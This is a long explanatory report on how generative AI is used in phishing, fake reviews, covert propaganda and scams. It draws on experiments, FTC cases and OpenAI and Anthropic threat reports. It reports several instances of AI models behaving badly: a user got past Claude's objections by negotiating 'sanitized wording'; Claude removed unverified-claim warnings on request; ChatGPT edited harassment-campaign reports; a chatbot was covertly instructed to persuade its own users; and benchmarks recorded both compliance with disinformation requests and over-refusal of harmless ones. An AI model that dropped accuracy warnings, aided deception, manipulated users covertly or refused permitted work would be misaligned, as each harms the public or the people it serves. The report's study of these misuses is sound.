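Czybik and colleagues assumed that a careful attacker would avoid online chatbots to stay secret. They used no advanced prompting and did not design the trial to measure refusals. They fine-tuned the model that wrote the personalised emails on invented examples from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also drafted the generic AI email, an invitation to a staff survey. A provider's refusals and account bans would affect an attacker working this way only while they prepared the examples.

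### From clicks to harm

A click is an early step towards a loss. For phishing that relies on a link, the expected damage of a campaign is roughly:

Loss = emails sent × share delivered × share clicked × share of clicks that lead to a compromise × average cost of a compromise

The experiments measured the third factor and parts of the second. Anyone who clicked in the Reuters or university trials saw a page explaining the exercise, so nobody knows how many would have entered a password. Someone who clicks to read about a research project hasn't been very reckless, and may become suspicious when the next page asks for a login. If more persuasive emails mainly attract such people, clicks will rise faster than losses. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, uses an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks to argue that organisations should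 count leaked credentials and reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks.

Defences that act after someone is deceived can also prevent the loss. One of the volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas, and his bank blocked the $200 charge. A second check at login can stop an attacker who has only a stolen password.

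Click rates can also understate the danger. Some scams don't depend on a link. A fake invoice works if someone pays it, and the consultancy in "Silver Lining Playbook" wanted a reply and a video call. An attacker trying to get into an organisation may also need only one employee to click. Suppose that each recipient independently has a 4% chance of clicking a generic email and a 10% chance of clicking a personalised one. If each person's chance is *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* people clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In an office of 20 people, personalisation raises that chance from 56% to 88%. With 100 people, the generic email already has a 98% chance of getting a click, so personalisation can add only about 2 percentage points. The relative uplift is therefore greatest against individuals and small groups.

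### More messages or more persuasive ones

The experiments give stronger evidence that AI makes tailored phishing cheap than that it makes phishing unusually persuasive. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or 3 cents each, which is about 30 cents per click at a click rate of 10%. The human expert needed seven minutes per email and got a click from about one in four, so each click took almost half an hour of skilled work. An attacker with one valuable target might still prefer the expert, but someone with thousands of targets would get far more clicks from the program, even though each email is less convincing.

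AI also seems to improve on the poor writing of much ordinary phishing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. But the participants had been asked to judge the emails, and the result shows only that AI outperforms typical criminals, not skilled ones.

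It is much harder to establish whether any of this has increased phishing. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. Neither the FBI's figures nor BMO's separate AI-written messages from the rest, so they can't show how much AI contributed. The head of BMO's cyberfraud unit is convinced that criminals are using AI to work faster and with more sophistication. Google's February report found that state-backed groups had come to rely on AI for research and phishing but had not yet gained any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. Google and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in such a conclusion, though it is consistent with experiments in which AI mostly saved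 time.

Bulk phishing also has to get past email filters, which catch much recycled material. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use real spam for their comparison group, many email programs blocked it, often because users had already reported the text or links. AI partly avoids this by writing a new message for each victim. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from filtering so that every email could reach its recipient, but they separately tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, which flagged 1 of 3,949. They note that the university could have blocked the emails by sender name, because the program reused a small set of invented senders.

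## Fake reviews and the dispute over tools that write them

A seller can post a chatbot's fake review unchanged, whereas a phishing email usually needs something the chatbot didn't write, such as a link or an account number. The review is deceptive because the supposed customer never used the product.

This makes a review probably the clearest case of a permitted output. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC's *Complaint* gives several examples, including one in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr produced a cheerful review in which a dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. As with the payment reminder, an honest customer could have used the same words, though a request for 50 reviews by 50 invented customers would reveal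 the plan to deceive.

### What the fraud needs besides text

A fake review has to appear somewhere shoppers will trust it to affect sales. The fraudster needs accounts that seem to belong to unrelated people and, on some sites, a record of a purchase. People who post fake political comments have much the same problem, because their comments have to seem to come from real citizens.

Years before ChatGPT, Fortune (2019) reported that brokers were recruiting real Amazon customers, paying them to write biased reviews and refunding their purchases. Because the purchases were genuine, the reviews could carry Amazon's "verified purchase" label. One specialist told the magazine that the label had become "worthless". He thought reviews posted by bots were much easier to catch than these.

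Besides the text of a review, Amazon's software considers links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, according to Fortune (2023). The company has also sued brokers of fake reviews. Amazon says that it uses AI to check each review before publishing it and that the vast majority appear immediately.

A chatbot saves little money for a broker who refunds reviewers' purchases, since even a $20 refund costs far more than paying someone to write a few sentences. It should help more on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase.

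### Telling AI-written reviews from human ones

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could distinguish real product reviews from reviews written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and easily fooled by fake complaints, while the models tended to accept most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

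Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and others in which people struggled to identify AI-generated reviews but a detector trained for the task performed well. Such detectors learn from examples, however, and *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new language models appear too quickly for anyone to collect sample reviews from all of them.

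Even a perfect detector of AI writing would make mistakes if used to detect fake reviews. It would flag a tourist's honest hotel review if she had used a chatbot to put it into English, and it would pass a fake five-star review that the hotel's manager typed himself. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, "fake" meant machine-written, so the results don't show how well people can spot a lie written by a person.

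### How common they are

Several published estimates of AI-written reviews come from companies that sell software for detecting them. Pangram, one of these companies, ran its detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling Amazon products. According to Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, the detector flagged 909 as AI-generated with high confidence. If it wrongly flagged one human-written review in 100, about 300 of the 909 would be mistakes.

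Pangram also found that 93% of the AI-written reviews had the "Verified Purchase" label. Brokers may have refunded the purchases, or most of the writers may have been real customers who used a chatbot. The figure means little without the same percentage for human-written reviews on those pages.

Some publicity treats AI-written reviews and fake reviews as the same thing. Journal of Cyber Policy's *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024) describes the same 31.5% as "likely AI-generated" below the headline. It is a press release that quotes Jonathan Gillham, whose company also sells AI detection.

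Estimates of fake reviews include those written by people, so they don't show how many AI wrote. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study that found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. Fortune mentions reports that put the share on Amazon between 15% and 40%. Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses, says it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has changed little from year to year. That might mean AI has made little difference, or that Trustpilot is missing the newer fakes.

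Researchers can also study the problem without judging the text. The economic study *Misinformation and Mistrust* identified products on Amazon whose sellers were buying fake reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, instead looked for sudden changes after AI improved. They took 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and noted when OpenAI had released models or cut prices. If fraudsters were using the models, reviews without a confirmed transaction should have changed after those dates more than verified reviews did:

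Effect = change in unverified reviews − change in verified reviews

In the week after a new AI model or price cut, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The shift came mainly after new models rather than price cuts, and was strongest for the businesses with the most and the fewest reviews. Lerman and colleagues think businesses were probably using AI to attack competitors, but they note that Trustpilot may have been better at removing fake praise. Honest customers could also explain part of the shift, since a better model makes it easier to write up a genuine complaint. The method measures only the reaction to each change, so it can't show what share of all reviews AI wrote.

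### The case against Rytr

Rytr offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a language and a tone, entered a few keywords and received up to three drafts. Users didn't need a jailbreak, or even to lie about their purpose, because reviews were one of the listed options. An unlimited subscription cost $29 a month.

The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each used the feature to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, about one every 68 seconds around the clock, which is too many to describe one customer's real experiences.

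The FTC accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, in two ways. First, it said Rytr had given other people the means to deceive consumers. Second, it called the service itself unfair, which under the Act requires a practice that meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
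- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Both charges relied heavily on the claim that the review feature had almost no legitimate use. The FTC argued that Rytr added specific details the user had never supplied, and that a review posted as written would therefore almost certainly be false. In a later letter defending the settlement, the agency also stressed that the tool could produce thousands of convincing reviews from almost no input.

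Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, said in a comment on the proposed settlement that fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences for violators, including platforms that tolerate or assist abuse.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 16 December 2024, barred Rytr for at least 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to" or promoted as generating reviews. That definition would not have covered a general chatbot that writes a review when a user asks for one, so the order could have had only a small effect on the supply of generated reviews.

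The two dissenting commissioners argued that a company shouldn't be held responsible for everything its customers do with a tool that has lawful uses. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the majority's theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared Rytr to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court declined to treat as unlawful merely because people could use it to copy television programmes illegally. In his view, the supplier of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. He said he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use, but he thought honest customers could use it to draft a review and then correct the draft.

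In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) defended even the drafts' invented details. She argued that a dog owner who reads a draft about reduced shedding might remember that her dog has been shedding more, and add that to her review. Holyoak also pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts.

The subscriber totals show that people generated more text than honest reviewing can explain, but not that any of it reached a shopper, which seriously weakens Rytr as an example of documented misuse. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". The pencil comparison also has a weakness, because a pencil maker keeps no record of what its customers write, whereas Rytr's records showed how many reviews each subscriber had generated.

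By the end of 2025, Ferguson was chairman of the FTC, and President Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the FTC had set the Rytr order aside. Ferguson and the only other commissioner on the case voted for the decision, and Rytr consented to it.

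The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissenters' reasoning. The agency held that Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material, that its product was not inherently deceptive, and that nobody had alleged that Rytr knew its customers were publishing false reviews. It also found that the original complaint had not shown that consumers were likely to be harmed. No court ruled on either of the agency's positions, so it remains unsettled whether records like Rytr's would give a company "reason to know" what a customer was doing.

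### The rule against fake reviews

Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a move from pursuing technology that people could misuse to pursuing the misuse itself. The FTC already had a rule for pursuing the misuse. *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (Gennaro, 2025) reports that the commissioners adopted it unanimously in August 2024, a month before they split over Rytr.

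The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying, selling or publishing fake reviews, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. A review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product, or materially misrepresents their experience. The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and hiding bad reviews while implying that none are missing. Courts can impose penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

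The definition covers fake reviews written with AI, but it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. Pangram therefore overstates the law when it says leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal in the United States. A customer who uses a chatbot to help describe a purchase truthfully has not written a fake review under this definition. Pangram's chief executive found the position in Britain less clear, complaining in TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert* that the regulator's 109-page draft guidance didn't mention AI.

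The FTC brought no public case under the Consumer Reviews Rule for more than a year. In December 2025, the same month it dropped the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the first public enforcement action under the rule.

TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, was the first company the FTC publicly accused of breaking the rule. In April 2026, the agency alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that customers had received free or discounted products for posting others. It also alleged that bots with fake profiles had posted software-generated comments on the company's social media pages. Ferguson, who had dissented over Rytr, voted for the case and wrote separately to stress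 its importance. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but because TruHeight and its owners couldn't afford the full amount, the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once they had paid $750,000.

In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised made-up local repair firms and employed no technicians. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the plaintiffs allege that the owner, employees and relatives posted fake reviews, some with pictures of real people, and that the company bought more. They are seeking civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule.

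In both cases, the authorities attributed the reviews to people and did not need to show that a chatbot had helped. In the Rytr case, the FTC had proof that AI had written the text but no proof that anyone had published it. The American cases therefore give little evidence of how much AI has added to review fraud, although they show that businesses can commit it without AI.

Enforcement against deceptive review practices continued into the autumn. In October, a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accused of defrauding people who sought help with sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). Newsroom America reports that the allegations included deceptive reviews. In December, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to a proposed $100 million settlement with the FTC. According to *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026), the agency's allegations about reviews were that Shein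 had suppressed negative ones.

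## Propaganda and covert influence

Covert influence operations, like fake reviews, have to seem to come from unconnected people. They need far more text than fake reviews do, and much of it resembles what newsrooms and marketing agencies produce every day.

### The production chain

Most of the work in an influence operation has a legitimate counterpart:

- rewriting news stories, as a local paper does with agency reports
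- translating articles and posts, as an international broadcaster does
- inventing personas, as advertisers do when they imagine typical customers
- writing comments in batches, as an agency does for a client's social media pages
- building software to manage many accounts, as marketing companies do to schedule posts

The operation becomes deceptive when someone presents the results as the work of independent journalists or ordinary citizens.

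OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes an operation it named "Data Center Bandwagon" to staff at what was probably a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and based some of them on reports in a real regional newspaper. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticise the country. ChatGPT also helped them write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and sorted usernames and links for their spreadsheets.

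Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint about electricity bills, so a model could not reasonably refuse to write it. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it depends on data centres.

Propagandists can use chatbots in exactly the same way marketers do. Anthropic describes a user in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user wanted the posts to read like spontaneous comments, and used the same template, word for word, to promote shops and consumer brands.

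### Seventy newsrooms behind one account

The largest network of fake news sites in Anthropic's September 2026 report belonged to a group it labels GTG-54002. Anthropic traced the group to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Over about ten weeks in mid-2025, the operators registered domains for roughly 70 sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. They then used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite articles by legitimate journalists.

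The operators automated most of this. Their software requested each article from Claude in a fixed format, with an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that it could publish the result directly and improve the site's position in search results. They published the articles under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

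Sometimes Claude rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. An editor might reasonably ask for a version of a story that appeals to conservative readers. The deception is much clearer to someone who sees both versions and knows that the same people are publishing them. Anthropic noticed the coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. It suspects that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict, but doesn't know who paid.

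Operations of this size used to need a large staff. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Anthropic linked all 70 sites in the French network to a single Claude account, though it doesn't say how many people worked on the network. The two operations' totals aren't directly comparable, because the Russian items included memes and short comments as well as longer pieces.

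### A chatbot at the Russian news desk

In the Russian operation GTG-24015, which already had an audience, four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. This work would normally take a team of sub-editors.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made claims from one source seem to come from several. A contractor used Claude to write articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it for headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one of these texts went on air.

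Some of the work was routine, such as translating articles and writing captions, but some was plainly dishonest. The former editor spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In another Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

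Anthropic could match only some of Claude's output to published material, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the broadcast text. Anthropic doesn't know how much of the outlets' output passed through Claude. Claude mainly saved the outlets labour. They could have published similar stories without AI, so their large audiences aren't a measure of Claude's contribution.

### Refusals and softer wording

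Claude was less willing to provide what BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, asked for. The company's operation, GTG-84005, sold a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, and a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote local reporting and republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source.

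The company also wanted dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one as material for political defamation and objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The user negotiated "sanitized wording" and kept building towards the same capability. The refusals didn't stop the project, but they may have removed some of the worst content, since Anthropic doesn't say how much milder the finished dossiers were. Some researchers would call this kind of rewording a jailbreak, and others wouldn't.

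Another refusal may have mattered more, because the request could have put real people in danger. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic, whom Anthropic linked to a Russian influence organisation, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user continued the propaganda without the names, attributing the claims to anonymous sources instead.

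According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The proposal included negative comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but this had no visible effect on the campaign. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI found posts online with a hashtag from the status report. The user's other reports described experiments with Chinese models that the police ran on their own computers, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether these had replaced ChatGPT in planning the campaign.

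The status reports openly described fake accounts and the harassment of dissidents, so ChatGPT had the context to recognise abuse, but it still edited them. However, editing a report about an operation contributes much less than planning the operation, and the reports gave OpenAI a detailed view of the programme. According to one, 300 people worked on influence operations in the user's province alone.

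In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested refusals more systematically. They collected harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets, left out any that a fact-checking model had rated true, and asked 17 AI models to write social media posts promoting the rest. They worded the request for each claim in four ways, ranging from a plain request to one that cast the model as an influencer or campaigner. An automated grader checked whether the answer repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

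Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 9% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.5%, and Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, in 90.7%. Across the models, simply asking for a post worked better than any more elaborate approach.

Some of the cautious models were also less useful for harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of requests to post uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95%. These figures slightly exaggerate the difference, because the grader penalized Haiku for sometimes adding unwanted advice about journalistic ethics. Even a model that refused every request for harmful claims could still help with much of an influence operation's work, such as translating true stories or sorting spreadsheets.

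### How far the operations spread

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, devised by the researcher Ben Nimmo, who has since co-written threat reports for OpenAI. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* explains that the scale measures whether an operation has spread beyond its original platform and community. It relies on evidence that outsiders can observe, because they rarely know what the operators wanted or whether the operation changed anyone's mind.

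| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts; "Tech and Tariffs", a Chinese campaign against American trade policy |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | GTG-54002's fake news sites; GTG-84005's election platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a Russian content farm (top of the category); an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh |
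| 4 | Mainstream media | Russian-backed radio in the Central African Republic; "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both at the low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people | The Russian operation with a sham think tank in Latin America, from October 2026 (OpenAI's rating, as Bot Mutiny reported it) |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these operations |

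Anthropic did not rate the Russian news desks, and OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" or the Chinese police campaign. OpenAI found no sign that "Data Center Bandwagon" had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

The operations in Category 4 reached it through established media. The radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast every day on FM. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and "No Bell" praised Russia's role in Africa. Neither attracted much attention on social media, but regional news sites published some of their articles. Many of the "No Bell" articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, apparently a fictitious academic.

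"Fish Food" offers the closest comparison between the effects of AI text and distribution. It supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and to accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one case, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI.

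The tweets had different wording, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. The first account had about 725 times as many followers as the second but got at least 2,600 times as many views, so something besides follower numbers must have contributed, perhaps the wording, a more active audience or X's recommendations. The comparison still shows that using AI was nowhere near enough to give a post an audience.

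The Chinese police reports also suggest that engagement was low. One claimed that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found that videos in the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each.

Ratings are low partly because companies intervene early. Anthropic shut down GTG-54002 before the network could build a real audience, so its Category 2 rating doesn't show what the network might have achieved in another year.

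The scale also misses harm that doesn't depend on a large audience, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues. In one case Anthropic described, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts while posing as him. Some of those contacts were in Iran, where talking to the wrong person about politics could be dangerous. The operation was in Category 2. The Chinese police reports similarly described forged documents and threats against individual dissidents, who could suffer even if hardly anyone else saw the campaign.

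### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence of how AI changes a real propaganda operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

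The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes along with the article. According to one note, the article was critical of American support for Ukraine and took a cynical tone towards the US government, a slant that an opinion magazine could also request. Other notes contained importance scores for stories, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to publish.

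After adopting AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had during a busy period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as new staff or more money.

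The site also drew on a wider range of sources. To measure the range of topics, the researchers estimated what proportion of each article, *p*, belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated its entropy:

Entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero if an article covers one topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly across several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix of topics within each article, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. Articles mentioned guns and crime more often after the change, even when the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

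Wack and colleagues then showed articles about Ukraine to 880 American adults, drawing ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more without a detectable loss of quality. Professional partisan outlets had written most of the older articles, so they were a reasonably demanding standard.

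The study measured how many articles the site published, not how many people read them. DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the constant flow of AI-rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, the stories that spread owed more to their human authors and the network promoting them than to AI.

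After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly created similar sites. Such networks can operate without a commercial chatbot. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes a Russian network, CopyCop, that ran over 300 sites using uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers.

### Whether the text persuades people

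*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI text with real propaganda more directly. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each read articles on two of the topics and gave their opinion on the other four without reading anything, which provided the baseline.

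| What people had read | Agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles, but a propagandist would have to guess which would work or test them first. Picking the highest of three results also favours articles that did well by luck. The other figures are better evidence that a model now several generations old could nearly match real propaganda with little human help.

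Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI persuades better than people. In one with 25,982 participants, listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI text on policy issues moved opinion by 9 percentage points and human text by 8. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the strongest models beat expert human persuaders in written conversation, even though the experts had prepared and had incentives to do well. Models may have an advantage in conversation that they lack in a fixed article, because they can answer each objection.

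In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure participants encountered the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. The researchers gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some participants, they instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

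The open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of subtle persuasion (0.034). Forty per cent of the people assigned to subtle persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged discussion of the economy. The open conversation also had an advantage because people gave their opinions immediately afterwards, before any effect could fade. The experiment tested a chatbot's influence on its own users, so it can't measure the effect of posts or fake news sites, but it does show how much of a persuasive effect can disappear when people are free to talk or read about something else.

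### Weighing reach against persuasion

A simple way to combine these findings is to multiply the size of the audience by the effect on each person:

Total effect = people reached × average change in each person

Propaganda's reach varies far more than its persuasiveness. The most-viewed tweet in the "Fish Food" batch had at least 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, the best GPT-3 articles raised agreement by 28 percentage points and the full set by 19, so the best were about 1.5 times as effective. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content but is rarely that much more persuasive.

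This supports OpenAI's conclusion that whether an operation reached people depended more on distribution than on AI text. AI can still help an outlet with an established audience publish in more languages with fewer staff, as it did for the Russian news desks. Goldstein and colleagues note that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on accounts and websites that look credible. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will help organisations with few resources most, because better-funded groups could already produce what they needed.

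AI can also help build the means of distribution, which makes it harder to separate the two explanations. The Malaysian platform used Claude to manage its fake accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. Its dashboards recorded millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures and found no evidence that the operation had reached real communities. Artificial views might make a politician look popular or cause a platform to recommend a post, but they don't mean that anyone has read it.

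## Scam scripts and automated conversations

A scammer has to keep one person talking, sometimes for weeks, until that person sends money. Someone has to write every reply, often in a language the scammer speaks badly. The crime syndicates behind the largest scams put hundreds of people to work on this, many of them trafficking victims. Chatbots now help with much of the writing, and some hold the conversations themselves.

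### First contact, emotion and money

OpenAI finds that most scams it disrupts follow the same three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting:

- The ping is the first contact, such as an advert, a text message or a reply to somebody's post.
- The zing stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money or fear of an unpaid fine.
- The sting takes the money, usually as an investment, a deposit or a fee.

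The text for a ping can be completely innocent. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. The scammers often posted such comments in reply to posts about golf by American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. Text for the zing is harder to judge because novelists and people who are dating also ask for help with flirtatious messages. Text for the sting is the most revealing, since few honest people need a message demanding a deposit before releasing someone's winnings. A refusal is therefore most likely at the end of the scam, when the victim already trusts the scammer and a clumsy message written without AI may be enough.

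Much of what scammers ask chatbots to do falls outside the stages of a scam. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of their requests were for fairly simple tasks such as translation. One centre, very probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft staff announcements, manage its accounts and assign desks and dormitory places.

Even a translation request can expose a scam if it includes enough of the text. A Cambodian group invited people to WhatsApp chats in which an "investment expert" and several investors appeared to discuss their trades. The scammers had written the lines for all half a dozen speakers and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, which made it look like a script.

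### A dating agency in Cambodia

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", an operation that used a fake dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, had several ChatGPT accounts and also connected their own software to OpenAI's models.

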